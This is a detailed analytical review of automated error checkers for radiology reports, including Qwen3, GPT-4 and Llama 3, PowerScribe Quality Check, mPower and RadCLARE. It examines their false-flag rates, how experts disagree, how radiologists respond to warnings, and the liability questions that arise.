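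Leaving typing errors out of the count would have lowered Qwen3's PPV only modestly, provided that Qwen3 had ignored them too. The radiologists' scores on the 300 reports imply that roughly 55% of the Kunming errors were factual, a group that includes typing and formatting slips. If these slips made up half of all the errors, leaving them out would have reduced prevalence to 2.3%. Had Qwen3 ignored them and raised the same 490 false flags, its PPV would still have been about 82%. If it had flagged them and the researchers had scored those flags as false, as Kim and colleagues did, the PPV would have been about 45%. A department that doesn't want to hear about typing errors should therefore make sure that its checker doesn't look for them.

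The definition of an omission probably made more difference. In Kunming, an omission was a finding described in the findings section but absent from the impression, or the reverse. Taken literally, this means that leaving a harmless old cyst out of the impression is an error, even if the radiologist did it on purpose. A flag on the cyst would then count as correct in Kunming but false in a study where only omissions that mattered counted as errors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the interpretive labels remained subjective, so the experts may not have applied the definition this strictly.

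The experts also judged only the text. They counted any disagreement between the findings and the impression as an error, without having to establish which was right. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, required confirmation from the images. The Kunming rule suits a tool that only reads text, but under it, some flags count as correct that a radiologist might dismiss after looking at the scan.

Preparing the reports may also have helped. Before running Qwen3, the researchers removed everything except the type of scan, the examination, the findings and the impression. Kim and colleagues' extractor did much the same. No study has varied the model, the definition of an error and the preparation one at a time, so nobody knows how much each contributed.

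### The experts disagreed more often than Qwen3 was wrong

Before their discussion, the two experts in Kunming disagreed on 2.07% of the reports, or about 1,980, which is four times the number of Qwen3's false flags. Their kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, was 0.783. That level of agreement is fairly typical. When two readers marked errors in 1,000 reports to test *RadCLARE*, another Chinese checker, their kappa was 0.77. Shen and colleagues compared 12 radiologists in pairs and found kappas from 0.02 to 0.66.

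Based on the experts' published agreement rates, both marked an error in about 3,800 reports, and only one did in the 1,980 disputed reports. The final list had 4,431 reports. If it kept every report that both had marked and added none that both had passed, the discussion confirmed errors in about 630 of the disputed reports and cleared about 1,350.

By this reconstruction, the average expert working alone would have had a PPV of 86% and a sensitivity of 93% against the final list, both slightly lower than Qwen3's. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the experts, who had to stay alert through tens of thousands of mostly clean reports, but it suggests that Qwen3's flags were wrong no more often than one careful reader's.

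Qwen3's PPV would have changed under a different rule for settling disputes between the experts. The model raised about 4,880 flags. If an error had counted only when both experts marked it independently, at most 3,800 of those flags could have been correct, a PPV of no more than 78%. If one expert's mark had been enough, the PPV would have been at least 90%.

Disagreement of this kind is inherent in judging radiology reports. Brady (2017), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, describes a report as an opinion reached by weighing evidence, which makes errors difficult to define. Researchers still have to choose a definition, and their choice affects the count of false flags. In *Detecting Laterality Errors in Combined Radiographic Studies* (2025), a radiologist labelled ambiguous cases as having no side error, because checking them would have required the images. A flag on one of those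 cases would count as false even if the side was wrong.

Zhou and colleagues went further and removed controversial reports before their test. This probably helps explain the low false-positive rates they found for the models (3% to 5%) and for radiologists (0% to 1%). In Shen and colleagues' study, which also mixed clean reports with ones containing errors, radiologists raised false flags on 2% to 8% of the reports. In Zhou and colleagues' test, the false-positive rate was 13% for doctors from other specialties and 17% for people who weren't doctors, evidently because they mistook normal radiology usage for errors.

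At sign-off, the radiologist who wrote the report decides whether a flag is right. About 14% of the errors on the final Kunming list (630 of 4,431) had been marked by only one of the two experts. The other expert probably overlooked some of these and would have corrected them if flagged, but may have read others and found them acceptable. A radiologist who shared that view would override the flag in good faith, and a study that used the final list would record this as ignoring a correct warning.

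### Requiring two models to agree

Another way to reduce false flags is to raise one only when two models find the same error. In the New York test, run at Weill Cornell Medicine on chest X-ray reports of patients with heart failure, GPT-4 and the specially trained Llama 3 had to find the same type of error in a report. They did so in 606 of 55,339. Yifan Peng, one of the study's leaders, explains in RSNA's *Generative LLMs as Automatic Proofreaders of Radiology Reports* that this vote makes a correct detection more likely. (RSNA is the Radiological Society of North America.)

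Suppose the models make their mistakes independently, each catches 70% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of clean reports, and 1% of reports contain an error. One model alone has a PPV of 12%. Both models wrongly flag the same clean report only 0.25% of the time (5% of 5%), so requiring both models to agree raises the PPV to 66%. But both catch the same error only 49% of the time, so requiring agreement increases the share of errors missed from 30% to 51%.

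Real models share some mistakes, so the vote removes fewer false flags. These two were probably less independent than most pairs. The researchers trained Llama 3 on errors that GPT-4 had written, so it partly learned from GPT-4 what an error looks like.

Two radiologists checked 200 flagged reports, including 50 for each type of error. The table uses the breakdown in *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports*. The sensitivities come from an earlier test on reports with artificial errors. The last column multiplies them, which assumes that the models' misses are independent.

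| Type of error | Confirmed by both radiologists | Confirmed by at least one | Llama 3 sensitivity | GPT-4 sensitivity | Estimated sensitivity of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or misheard word | 84% | 96% | 76% | 39% | 29% |
| Wrong side | 60% | 76% | 72% | 85% | 61% |
| Altered detail | 30% | 92% | 64% | 64% | 40% |
| Missing or extra "no" | 24% | 62% | 69% | 75% | 52% |

Flags for wrong words were the most reliable, but the vote probably missed most of these errors. Both models had to flag an error for it to count, so the vote couldn't catch more than the weaker model, GPT-4, which found only 39% of wrong words. A department that wanted to catch misheard words would do better with Llama 3 alone, if it could tolerate the extra false flags.

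The two radiologists who checked the flags disagreed most about altered details, such as a change in a measurement or in whether a finding has grown since the last scan. In one report, an opaque area over the left lung was described as unchanged in the findings but as increased in the impression. For 31 of the 50 flags of this type, one radiologist confirmed an error and the other did not. They disagreed on only 6 flags for wrong words.

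The researchers checked the same number of flags of each type, regardless of how common that type was among the 606. The PPV across all 606 may therefore differ from the sample's 50%, which counts only errors that both radiologists confirmed. If the rates in the table hold, it could be anywhere from about a third to nearly three-quarters. At the sample's rates, about 300 of the 606 reports contained an error that both radiologists would confirm, and about 490 contained one that at least one radiologist would confirm.

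The vote raised 2 to 6 false flags per thousand reports and Qwen3 raised about 5, so a radiologist would have had a similar number to dismiss with either checker. But Qwen3 raised 46 correct flags per thousand reports, while the vote raised only 5 to 9. Errors may have been rarer in New York, where the researchers looked for fewer types of error, or the vote may have missed more of them. Nobody read the reports that only one model flagged or that neither flagged, so the study doesn't show which explanation is right.

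### Flags without a radiologist at sign-off

None of these studies measured how radiologists respond to flags at sign-off. The radiologists in the New York test only judged whether flags on old reports were correct, although Peng told RSNA that the software could act like a proofreader sitting beside the radiologist. Li and colleagues say future studies should follow checkers in use and record how often radiologists override them.

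The Kunming study came closest to measuring what radiologists thought of the flags. The three radiologists from the 300-report comparison rated Qwen3's explanations of the errors it had found at an average of 4.57 out of 5. All of those reports contained real errors. Nobody rated the explanations that came with false flags on clean reports, which may have been just as convincing. If they were, some radiologists might change a correct report because of a false flag, which would be automation bias.

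When 90% of flags are correct, a radiologist would have little reason to ignore them, so complacency becomes the greater concern. Only about one unflagged report in 2,000 in Kunming contained an error on the experts' list. A radiologist who reviewed 100 reports a day and relied entirely on Qwen3 would miss one of these errors about once a month. That estimate leaves out reports that are consistent but describe the images wrongly, because the experts never saw the images.

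## Left-right and sex-mismatch warnings in commercial reporting software

For years, radiologists' commercial dictation software has included checkers much simpler than Qwen3. These look mainly for the wrong side of the body and for anatomy that doesn't fit the patient's sex. Naming the wrong side can lead a surgeon to operate on a healthy kidney. A sex mismatch often means the radiologist has used the wrong template or opened the wrong patient's report.

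### What Quality Check compares

Microsoft's PowerScribe One has a checker called Quality Check. Its help page, *Quality Check*, describes three checks that run during dictation. The first compares the side in the report with the side in the order, so it flags a report on the right wrist if the doctor ordered an X-ray of the left. The second compares the patient's recorded sex with sex-specific words in the report, such as "uterus" or "prostate". The third searches the findings and impression for terms that the hospital has listed as urgent, so it looks for findings that may need quick action rather than for errors.

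Both mismatch checks depend on information from outside the report. An order for an abdominal CT doesn't specify a side, so by this description Quality Check would have no side to compare against if a report put a ureter stone on the left in the findings and on the right in the impression. The three-step o3 design could catch that contradiction, but it discards the report's header, so it might miss a report that describes the wrong wrist throughout.

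Quality Check raises no sex-mismatch flags for patients whose recorded sex is non-binary. It could still flag a correct report about a transgender man who has a uterus if his record lists him as male.

The pop-up at signing reads "Unresolved discrepancies have been detected". Microsoft's training unit *Leverage Quality Check* tells radiologists to correct the report if the alert is right, and to confirm and proceed on their clinical judgement if they expected the alert. Microsoft's *Dictate, edit, and send a report for review* advises users to read the report through themselves, as well as deal with the flags, before sending it to a senior colleague.

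### Who can turn the warnings off

Radiologists can turn off each type of warning in their preferences, as long as they leave at least one of the three on. Someone tired of false left-right warnings can therefore turn off both mismatch checks and keep the check for urgent results. A separate setting controls the message at sign-off. When it is off, radiologists see warnings only during dictation.

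The older PowerScribe 360 had a similar feature called Assure, made by Nuance, which Microsoft later bought. Users could set Assure to run only when they said "Start Assure". Even on the automatic setting, it did not run when a radiologist signed a report from the program's Explorer window instead of the report editor.

By contrast, RadPair's *Transcript Checkers* describes two checkers that individual users can't disable. One looks for left-right errors and the other for confusion between hand bones (metacarpals) and foot bones (metatarsals). Users can click "Proceed Anyway" and sign, but the system logs that it displayed a warning.

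There is a case for letting radiologists turn these warnings off, because for someone who habitually clicks OK without reading, the pop-up adds a click and protects nobody. But turning it off also removes the correct warnings, and a department that doesn't check its users' settings may not realize that half its radiologists have disabled them.

### Most of mPower's side flags were false

Nobody appears to have published a count of Quality Check's false flags. The nearest evidence comes from mPower, another Microsoft product, which searches reports after radiologists have written them. Microsoft's *Review the Mismatch Dashboard in mPower* describes a list of possible left-right, age and sex errors from the last 30 days, which staff open and review one at a time.

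In *Assessing Laterality Errors in Radiology*, Kathait and colleagues (2024) selected 898 of 1,124 reports that mPower had flagged for side errors. The selected reports covered X-ray, CT, MRI and ultrasound, and a radiologist checked each one. Of these, 324 contained a side error. The other 574 flags (64%) were false.

Quality Check's PPV could be higher or lower than mPower's. Radiologists may have fixed some side errors before mPower searched the reports, perhaps because Quality Check had warned them, which would lower mPower's PPV. The researchers also chose the 898 reports to cover every type of scan, so the PPV among all 1,124 may differ. A PPV of 36% doesn't show how often a radiologist would see a false flag, because that also depends on how many reports were searched. The 574 false flags would be a nuisance in 10,000 reports but barely noticeable in a million.

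Kathait and colleagues then tried a generative AI prototype called ATARI as a second check on 237 of the reports mPower had flagged, 118 with real errors and 119 without. Using the text alone, ATARI correctly found no side error in 115 of 118 error-free reports (97%). With the images as well, it was right on 116. The abstract doesn't explain why only 118 of the 119 error-free reports were scored.

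The abstract gives ATARI's accuracy only on the false flags, so the figures don't show whether it also kept the real errors. A tool that dismissed every flag would score 100% on that measure. If ATARI kept all the real errors, it would leave about 15 of the 574 false flags and raise the PPV from 36% to 96%. The comparison with mPower is also unfair, because the researchers built the sample from mPower's own flags. This guaranteed that mPower would be wrong on half of the sample, and it meant the study couldn't test whether ATARI finds errors that mPower misses.

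### Why correct reports name both sides

A simple side checker looks for "left" or "right" near the name of a body part and compares it with the order. This works well for a short report on one wrist, because the radiologist seldom has a reason to mention the other. Longer reports are harder to check because they may mention both sides. An abdominal CT shows two kidneys, and a radiologist may compare a swollen ankle with the healthy one or with an old scan. RadPair lists comparing the current right ankle with an earlier image of the left as a typical cause of false warnings.

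RadPair's checker avoids many false flags by skipping any examination that covers both sides, so it can't catch a fracture dictated for the wrong knee when the X-ray covers both.

The problem gets worse when one report covers several examinations, as Weng and colleagues found in *Detecting Laterality Errors in Combined Radiographic Studies*. They examined 10,000 X-ray reports from the three branches of Chi Mei hospital in Taiwan, 7,000 of which covered more than one order. In one example, a doctor orders X-rays of the chest and the left shoulder, and the radiologist reports a fracture of the right collarbone. This finding is reasonable under the chest heading, because a chest X-ray shows both collarbones, but it must be a mistake under the left shoulder heading. A checker therefore has to work out which examination each sentence refers to. However, radiologists at the hospital don't have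 to use headings, and in 2,675 of the combined reports they merged the findings from several examinations into one paragraph.

Exempting combined reports would not be a good solution, because they also have a higher rate of real errors (1.47%, compared with 0.57% for reports on a single examination).

Weng and colleagues tested several checkers on 1,804 reports from a branch whose reports they had not used in development. Only 18 contained a left-right error. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

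| Checker | Errors found (of 18) | False flags | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 10 | 2 | 83% |
| Rules adapted to individual radiologists' phrasing | 14 | 2 | 88% |
| GPT-4o extracts body parts and sides, rules compare them | 16 | 7 | 70% |
| GPT-4o alone | 16 | 57 | 22% |

On an artificial test set in which half the reports contained an error, 98% of GPT-4o's flags were correct. The researchers attribute the lower share on real reports mainly to the rarity of errors, but reports that combined several orders also contributed. Each additional order raised the odds that a GPT-4o flag was false by 79%. Of GPT-4o's 59 mistakes on the real reports, 28 came from treating acceptable wording, such as describing both sides together, as a side error. Another nine came from inconsistent reasoning, such as concluding that there was no side error but flagging the report anyway.

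The combination of GPT-4o and rules did better because GPT-4o only had to identify the body parts and sides, and fixed rules compared them. Five of its seven false flags were on reports in which the radiologist had deliberately compared the two sides. The rules alone had avoided these false flags by luck, because they listed some body parts only in the singular and the radiologists had used the plural. When GPT-4o standardised the wording, the rules matched the terms and flagged the reports.

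Experts rarely disagree about side errors, which makes false flags easier to measure. A second radiologist independently labelled 500 of the Taiwanese reports and disagreed with the first on only one. The two experts in Kunming, who also had to judge omissions and contradictions, disagreed about 2% of the time.

### What radiologists did when a hospital notified them

Minn, Zandieh and Filice (2015) tested an early in-house system in *Improving Radiology Report Quality by Rapidly Notifying Radiologist of Report Errors*. Their program searched reports for keywords, compared them with the type of examination and the patient's sex, and notified the radiologist of any mismatch. To see whether the notifications made a difference, they also ran the program on reports from the four months before they developed it. Two radiologists reviewed the flagged reports from both periods.

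| | 4 months before | 15 months after |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 82,353 | 309,304 |
| Flags | 198 | 628 |
| Flags that were correct | 116 (59%) | 285 (45%) |
| Real errors that radiologists corrected | 17 (15%) | 239 (84%) |

The share of reports that still contained a left-right or sex error the program could detect fell from about 12 in every 10,000 before the notifications to about 1.5 afterwards. This drop is some of the best evidence that radiologists act on a checker's flags, even when more than half of them are false.

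They may have done so because the flags were rare. The program flagged about two per 1,000 reports, so a radiologist who reads 100 reports a day would see roughly one flag a week. The three-step o3 design would produce about nine a day. False flags stayed at about one per 1,000 reports in both periods, and the PPV fell only because there were fewer real errors to find.

Real errors, including those that radiologists went on to correct, fell from 14 to 9 per 10,000 reports. If radiologists had become complacent and stopped checking the side because the software would do it for them, that number should have risen. Perhaps the notifications reminded them to be careful. But the study had no comparison group, so something else that changed at the hospital over those 19 months could have reduced the errors. As Weng and colleagues point out, the researchers also reviewed only flagged reports, so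 they could not tell how many errors the program missed.

### No published override rates

The 46 real errors that stayed uncorrected, 16% of the total, are the closest figure to an override rate for left-right and sex-mismatch warnings. Some radiologists may have read the notification and dismissed it, while others may never have opened it.

There seems to be no published figure for how often radiologists click OK and continue past Quality Check's warnings, or for how many have switched the mismatch checks off. Prescribing alerts are much better studied. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* cites override rates of 49% to 96% for the alerts doctors see when they place orders. Those rates don't apply directly to left-right warnings, which may be much rarer, or to checkers such as *RadCLARE* in Wuhan, which alerts radiologists only after they have finalised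 the report.

Software companies could collect the missing data fairly easily. Nuance's Assure already put an X beside each discrepancy that a radiologist chose to ignore. Weng and colleagues propose a warning before sign-off with one-click options to revise or proceed. They also suggest that hospitals store every alert, the radiologist's response and the software version to help trace the causes of false flags. But a lawyer could also use these records to show that a radiologist had seen a correct warning and signed anyway.

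### What mock jurors made of ignored AI findings

Court cases are of little help in judging how much an ignored warning matters. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, researchers have turned to hypothetical cases because most malpractice claims end in private settlements and the rest can take years.

Bernstein, Baird and colleagues ran the main experiment, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They recruited 1,334 American adults, who each read about a radiologist being sued by a patient or family for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. They randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of the case. In one, the radiologist had no AI. In the others, an AI system that reads images had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned how often the AI was wrong.

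Xi and Shroff (2025), in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, give the question that everyone then answered: "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" A "no" counted as siding with the patient. The table uses the percentages in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

| What the jurors read | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: lung cancer |
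|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but 50% of its positive results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When a radiologist disagreed with an AI that turned out to be right, the share of jurors who blamed the radiologist rose by 17 percentage points in the brain bleed case and 13 or 14 in the cancer case. In an interview for Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein suggested that people tend to think AI gets everything right.

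Telling jurors about the AI's errors helped the radiologist more in the brain bleed case than in the cancer case. For the brain bleed, learning that half of the AI's positive results were false removed the whole penalty. For the cancer, it lowered the share siding with the patient by less than six percentage points, which could be chance with only about 135 people in each group. According to AuntMinnie, the researchers suggested that jurors may have judged the severity of the two cases differently.

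In a second experiment by the same group, 282 participants acting as jurors read about a brain bleed that the AI had flagged and the radiologist had missed. According to *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 jurors (75%) sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. When the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the result, 74 of 140 (53%) sided with the patient.

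### From missed bleeds to wrong sides

None of these jurors considered a flag on the text of a report, and they may well have judged one differently. Missing a faint bleed is a failure of perception that a competent radiologist can repeat on a second look at the same scan. Writing "left" for "right" is a slip that the radiologist can confirm by looking at the images or the order. Jurors may therefore be less forgiving of someone who clicked past a correct side warning, since checking it would have taken seconds. But they might blame a radiologist for writing the wrong side even without a warning, in which case the warning would add little to the blame.

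The 50% error rate that jurors heard is the share of positive results that are false, or 100% minus the PPV. That share was 64% for mPower's side flags and about 95% for GPT-4 on head CT reports, so a radiologist who had overridden a correct flag from either could argue that most such flags were wrong. The same argument would be weak for Qwen3 in Kunming, where only 10% of flags were wrong. Overriding a more precise checker might therefore carry more legal risk, although the experiment tested no rate other than 50%.

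Jurors were not significantly more lenient toward radiologists when the AI had also missed the abnormality, unless they learned how rarely its negative results were wrong. A radiologist who skipped self-editing because the checker had raised no flags would probably have little legal protection either.

The second experiment suggests that what a radiologist does after a warning could matter. By the time a text checker raises one, the radiologist has already read the images and dictated a report. Going back to the images would amount to the second look that made jurors more lenient. A log of the time between the warning and the click might show whether the radiologist did this or clicked OK straight away.

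These are guesses about jurors, and Xi and Shroff note that jurors in a real trial would hear far more detail. They would hear about a flag only if evidence of it survived. RadPair's log would show that a warning had appeared. Microsoft doesn't say in its help pages for Quality Check whether PowerScribe One keeps a record when a radiologist clicks OK, but a hospital that also uses mPower may still have the mismatch on its dashboard.

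Fear of a lawsuit could also change how radiologists respond to false flags. Baird told Penn State that the consequences of wrongly disagreeing with AI give radiologists an incentive to go along with it. When AI reads images, this can lead to unnecessary scans and follow-up. A radiologist whose report is being checked might delete a useful comparison with the other side of the body just to clear the warning before signing. Turning off the left-right check would avoid that pressure, but a patient's lawyer could then ask why the radiologist had disabled it. Neither experiment included a radiologist who had turned off such a check.

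## RadCLARE in Wuhan: pop-up warnings across 873,030 reports

The largest deployment of a checker with published results was at Wuhan Union Hospital in central China. It covered 873,030 reports, nearly three times the 309,304 covered by Minn, Zandieh and Filice's notifications. From July 2023, a program called RadCLARE checked each report that the hospital's radiologists submitted and showed a pop-up if it found an error. According to *RadCLARE*, its developers' study of the program, the share of reports with an error fell from 4.19% to 0.85%. This is hard to interpret because RadCLARE itself almost certainly counted the errors. Taken at face value, the fall means that radiologists kept acting on the pop-ups for 16 months and did not become careless.

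### A pop-up seconds after submission

The developers, based at the hospital and a Beijing software company, started from BERT, a 2019 language model that is small by today's standards. They trained it on about 1.4 million reports proofread by 16 radiologists, and on copies they altered by swapping, dropping or inserting words.

RadCLARE looks for words that don't fit their context. In one example from its developers, a report says "left lung business" instead of "left lung upper lobe". The Chinese words for "business" and "upper lobe" sound almost alike, so someone typing by sound can easily pick the wrong one. The program also extracts terms such as sides, body parts, units and sex-specific anatomy, and compares them with a database of valid and invalid combinations. A prostate in a woman's report, for example, would be invalid.

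Within a few seconds of the radiologist submitting a report, a pop-up shows the number of errors, highlights them in the text and suggests corrections. RadCLARE never changes the text itself. The pop-up can't interrupt dictation because it appears after the radiologist has finished self-editing. However, a radiologist who expects it might submit a rougher draft.

### An 80% fall, mostly in spelling mistakes

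The developers compared 571,264 reports from the year before RadCLARE (July 2022 to June 2023) with 873,030 from the 16 months after its introduction (July 2023 to October 2024). The error rate fell by about four-fifths for each of CT, MRI and X-ray. It also fell on day and night shifts, and among senior and less senior radiologists. At the old rate, about 29,000 more of the later reports would have contained an error.

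The table converts the published counts to rates per 100,000 reports.

| Type of error | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 4,185 | 849 | 80% |
| Spelling mistake | 4,126 | 872 | 79% |
| Wrong side | 64 | 24 | 62% |
| Wrong unit | 20 | 6 | 72% |
| Sex mismatch | 40 | 12 | 69% |
| Age mismatch | 37 | 23 | 38% |
| Wording from another type of scan | 179 | 90 | 50% |
| Other | 194 | 103 | 47% |

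Nearly all the errors were spelling mistakes, which include wrong words that sound like the right ones. Errors of the other types fell by about half overall. Spelling mistakes are the easiest to correct because the radiologist can usually accept the suggested word without reopening the images. Radiologists may well respond less readily to a checker that mostly flags omissions and contradictions.

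The number of spelling mistakes after RadCLARE's introduction (7,614) is higher than the total for all errors (7,408). One figure may be a count of individual mistakes and the other a count of reports, since one report can contain several mistakes. The mismatch is too small to affect the overall result, but it makes the breakdown less trustworthy.

The hospital had no comparison group, so something else that changed around July 2023 could have contributed to the fall in the error rate. The developers ran a regression on the monthly error rates to account for some of the alternatives. Error rates were higher in months with more reports and in months with a larger share of MRI. Neither pattern explains the improvement, because the number of reports per month rose about 15% in the later period and the share of MRI barely changed. RadCLARE's introduction was still strongly associated with fewer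 errors after these adjustments.

The regression had no term for time, however, so it can't separate RadCLARE's effect from an improvement that was already under way. The size of the adjusted effect is also unclear. RadCLARE's coefficient was −1.035, which would be less than a third of the actual fall if it were in percentage points. The developers may have rescaled the error rate before running the regression, but they don't give the scale.

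### What the radiologists said

The developers sent a questionnaire to the 46 radiologists who used RadCLARE. Of these, 44 were satisfied with it, 43 agreed it made them more productive and 42 felt it reduced stress. Average ratings for qualities such as accuracy and convenience were all above 4 out of 5. Radiologists who saw mostly useless pop-ups would be unlikely to answer this way, so the survey is some evidence against severe alert fatigue.

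The radiologists' answers are not evidence against complacency, because none of the questions were about proofreading. Lower stress could even be a sign of complacency, if radiologists felt safe submitting a report they had read less carefully. The developers also acknowledge that the answers may have been biased in RadCLARE's favour, though they say the radiologists did not know their own institution had developed it.

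The developers' evidence on carefulness comes from conversations in which several radiologists said they had become more aware of these errors and took more care to avoid them. The developers don't report how many said this or whether they asked everyone. A radiologist who had started to skim drafts might not have noticed, and would have had little reason to tell colleagues who were evaluating the program.

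People can't report slips that they never noticed. In AuntMinnie's *Side discrepancy errors rare but significant*, Minal Jagtiani Sangwaiya, who led a study of side errors, says that self-reports and surveys probably understate medical errors by a factor of 20 or more. Even if the remarks in Wuhan are accurate, they don't rule out complacency. A radiologist might watch for the similar-sounding words that RadCLARE keeps flagging and pay less attention to everything else.

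### A checker that measures its own effect

The developers don't explain how they counted errors in 1.44 million reports, but RadCLARE itself probably produced the two error rates. The published categories are the same seven that the developers used to train it. The developers also say that they lacked the resources to review all the reports by hand, which would have taken about 24,000 hours at one minute per report, and that the count may therefore have missed a small number of errors.

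RadCLARE's error counts exclude errors it can't detect. Like other text-only checkers, it misses a misread image if the radiologist described it consistently. None of its named categories covers a finding left out of the impression, which was the most common error Shen and colleagues found in emergency reports.

These gaps affect the counts before and after unequally, which makes them matter more, because radiologists correct the errors that the pop-up shows them and leave the ones it misses. In the invented example below, a checker screens 10,000 reports and detects 86% of errors, which was RadCLARE's sensitivity in a test on 1,000 reports. In the middle column, radiologists edit their drafts as carefully as before and fix 80% of the detected errors. In the last column, they have become complacent and submit reports with twice as many errors, but fix 90% of the detected ones.

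| | Before the checker | With the checker, same self-editing | With the checker, worse self-editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors at submission | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Detectable errors left in the reports | 430 | 86 | 86 |
| Undetectable errors left in the reports | 70 | 70 | 140 |
| Fall according to the checker | | 80% | 80% |
| Real fall | | 69% | 55% |

The checker would measure the same 80% improvement in both cases, although complacency had doubled the errors that it can't detect. The reports would still be better than before, but by much less than the hospital thought.

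False flags also distort the measured error rate, because the checker counts each one as an error. If RadCLARE flags a correct word and the radiologist accepts the suggested replacement to clear the warning, the report gains an error but the measured error rate goes down.

Comparing rates of side errors across studies gives a rough idea of how much the result depends on the method. RadCLARE's baseline was 64 per 100,000 reports, close to the 69 per 100,000 that *Process improvement for reducing side discrepancies in radiology reports* found by hand count at another hospital. Sangwaiya's study, which left out errors that nobody had recognised, found only about 9 per 100,000. At the Chi Mei hospitals in Taiwan, Weng and colleagues read X-ray reports by hand and found about 570 per 100,000 among those covering a single examination. Every report in their study had an order that named a side,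 so the rate was bound to be higher than in Wuhan's mix of scans. It is unclear whether that explains the whole ninefold difference or whether RadCLARE also missed many side errors.

### An audit that doesn't fit the baseline

The developers compared RadCLARE with human readers once, on 1,000 reports from the baseline year. Two radiologists independently marked the errors, and a third checked for any they had missed. They found 506 errors. RadCLARE detected 437 of these (86%) and wrongly flagged 58 clean reports, for a PPV of 88%. It was weakest on side errors, missing 8 of 35.

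The published accuracy is possible only if each of the 506 errors was in a different report, so about half the sample contained an error. A random sample from a year with an error rate of 4.19% should have had about 42 such reports. Rarer types of error were even more overrepresented. For example, the sample contained 24 sex mismatches, when the baseline rate would give fewer than one. It seems much more likely that the developers chose reports rich in errors, although the study's abstract describes the selection as random. If the sample was random, the baseline error rate was too low by a factor of twelve.

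A sample rich in errors would explain the 506, but it would not explain why RadCLARE wrongly flagged 58 of 494 clean reports, or 12%. At that rate, it would flag about 12% of all reports even if none contained an error, so its raw flags could not have produced the baseline of 4.19% or the later 0.85%. Perhaps someone filtered the flags before counting them, or the clean reports in the sample were unusually difficult.

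The software may also have changed. The developers mention a "hot-fix mechanism" that lets RadCLARE learn from feedback and avoid repeating its mistakes. That is sensible in a product, but if the fixes made RadCLARE flag less over the 16 months, the measured error rate would have fallen even with no change in the reports. Running the same version on both periods would avoid this problem, but the developers don't say whether they did so.

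In daily use, the audit's 12% rate of false flags would mean about 140 false pop-ups a month for each of the 46 radiologists. If 0.85% of reports contained an error, only about 6% of flags would be correct, the same PPV as GPT-4 had on head CT reports. That is hard to reconcile with 44 satisfied users, so the rate was probably much lower in daily use.

All 1,000 audited reports came from the baseline year, so the audit could not show whether the reports improved. The radiologists could have tested this by also reading 1,000 random reports from each period, without knowing which period each came from. They would have expected to find errors in about 42 of the earlier reports and 8 or 9 of the later ones, a difference large enough to confirm or refute the main result. Side errors are so rare that they would need far larger samples.

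### Before or after the pop-up

The developers don't say whether they counted the later errors before or after radiologists responded to the pop-up, and each method would support a different conclusion.

If errors were counted after radiologists responded to the pop-up, the fall mostly reflects corrections. Assuming radiologists made as many slips as before, they fixed about 80% of the errors RadCLARE could detect, similar to the 84% in Minn, Zandieh and Filice's study. That would be good evidence against alert fatigue, at least for spelling mistakes. It would be weak evidence about complacency, because radiologists could have submitted worse drafts and relied on the pop-up to catch the errors.

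If the errors were counted before radiologists responded to the pop-ups, then radiologists were submitting reports with far fewer detectable errors. That would be strong evidence against complacency for these types of error and would agree with what the radiologists told the developers. It would not show how radiologists responded to the pop-ups that still appeared.

The study does not report how many pop-ups appeared or how often radiologists overrode them. It also does not show whether their responses to correct flags changed over the 16 months, which should be long enough for alert fatigue to develop. To find out, the hospital would need to store each report as submitted, the flags and the final text, and have someone judge which flags in a sample were correct. It could then compare the share of correct flags that radiologists acted on in the first few months with the share in the last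 few.

The submitted versions would also allow a test of complacency that doesn't depend on RadCLARE. When Vosshenrich and colleagues compared drafts with signed reports in Basel, they found an average of 4.1 changed words per report, from 0.2 for X-rays to 6.7 for MRI. A hospital could make the same comparison before and after it installs a checker. If trainees became complacent, their supervisors would have more to correct, including errors that the checker can't detect. But supervisors might become complacent too and make fewer changes, which would make the drafts look better than they were. An independent reader would still need to check some of the drafts.

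### Reminders as training

A checker could reduce errors by teaching radiologists which slips they tend to make. RadCLARE's developers compare its effect to that seen in a heart MRI study, where reporting scan times made the examinations shorter. Such learning may also explain why real errors fell after Minn, Zandieh and Filice's notifications began.

Feedback without a pop-up has worked elsewhere. The Medical University of South Carolina gave residents (trainee radiologists) lectures and sent them monthly emails about common errors. The number of erroneous reports fell significantly, according to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*, a news article from a radiology conference. Samuel Volin, who led the study, said residents became more "accountable" as well as more accurate. The emails may therefore have worked partly because residents knew someone was auditing their reports. A pop-up that only the author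 sees might not have the same effect.

The project in *Process improvement for reducing side discrepancies in radiology reports* had less success with education. Radiologists averaged 2.5 side errors a week at the start and made seven in the two weeks after an educational session, which is no improvement. The department then set its speech recognition software to print RIGHT and LEFT in capitals, and the average dropped to 0.85 a week over the next seven weeks. That is about six errors, where the old rate would predict 17 or 18. The numbers are small, but a drop that large is unlikely to be chance.

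Putting the side in capital letters makes it easier to notice while the radiologist is still editing. Unlike RadCLARE's pop-ups, the capitals appear whether or not the side is wrong, so there are no false flags to dismiss. Weng and colleagues describe a similar system by Landau and colleagues, which highlights side terms for the radiologist to review before finalising the report. Neither design needs the radiologist to remember a past mistake, whereas RadCLARE's pop-ups arrive after submission and can improve the next draft only if the radiologist learns from them.

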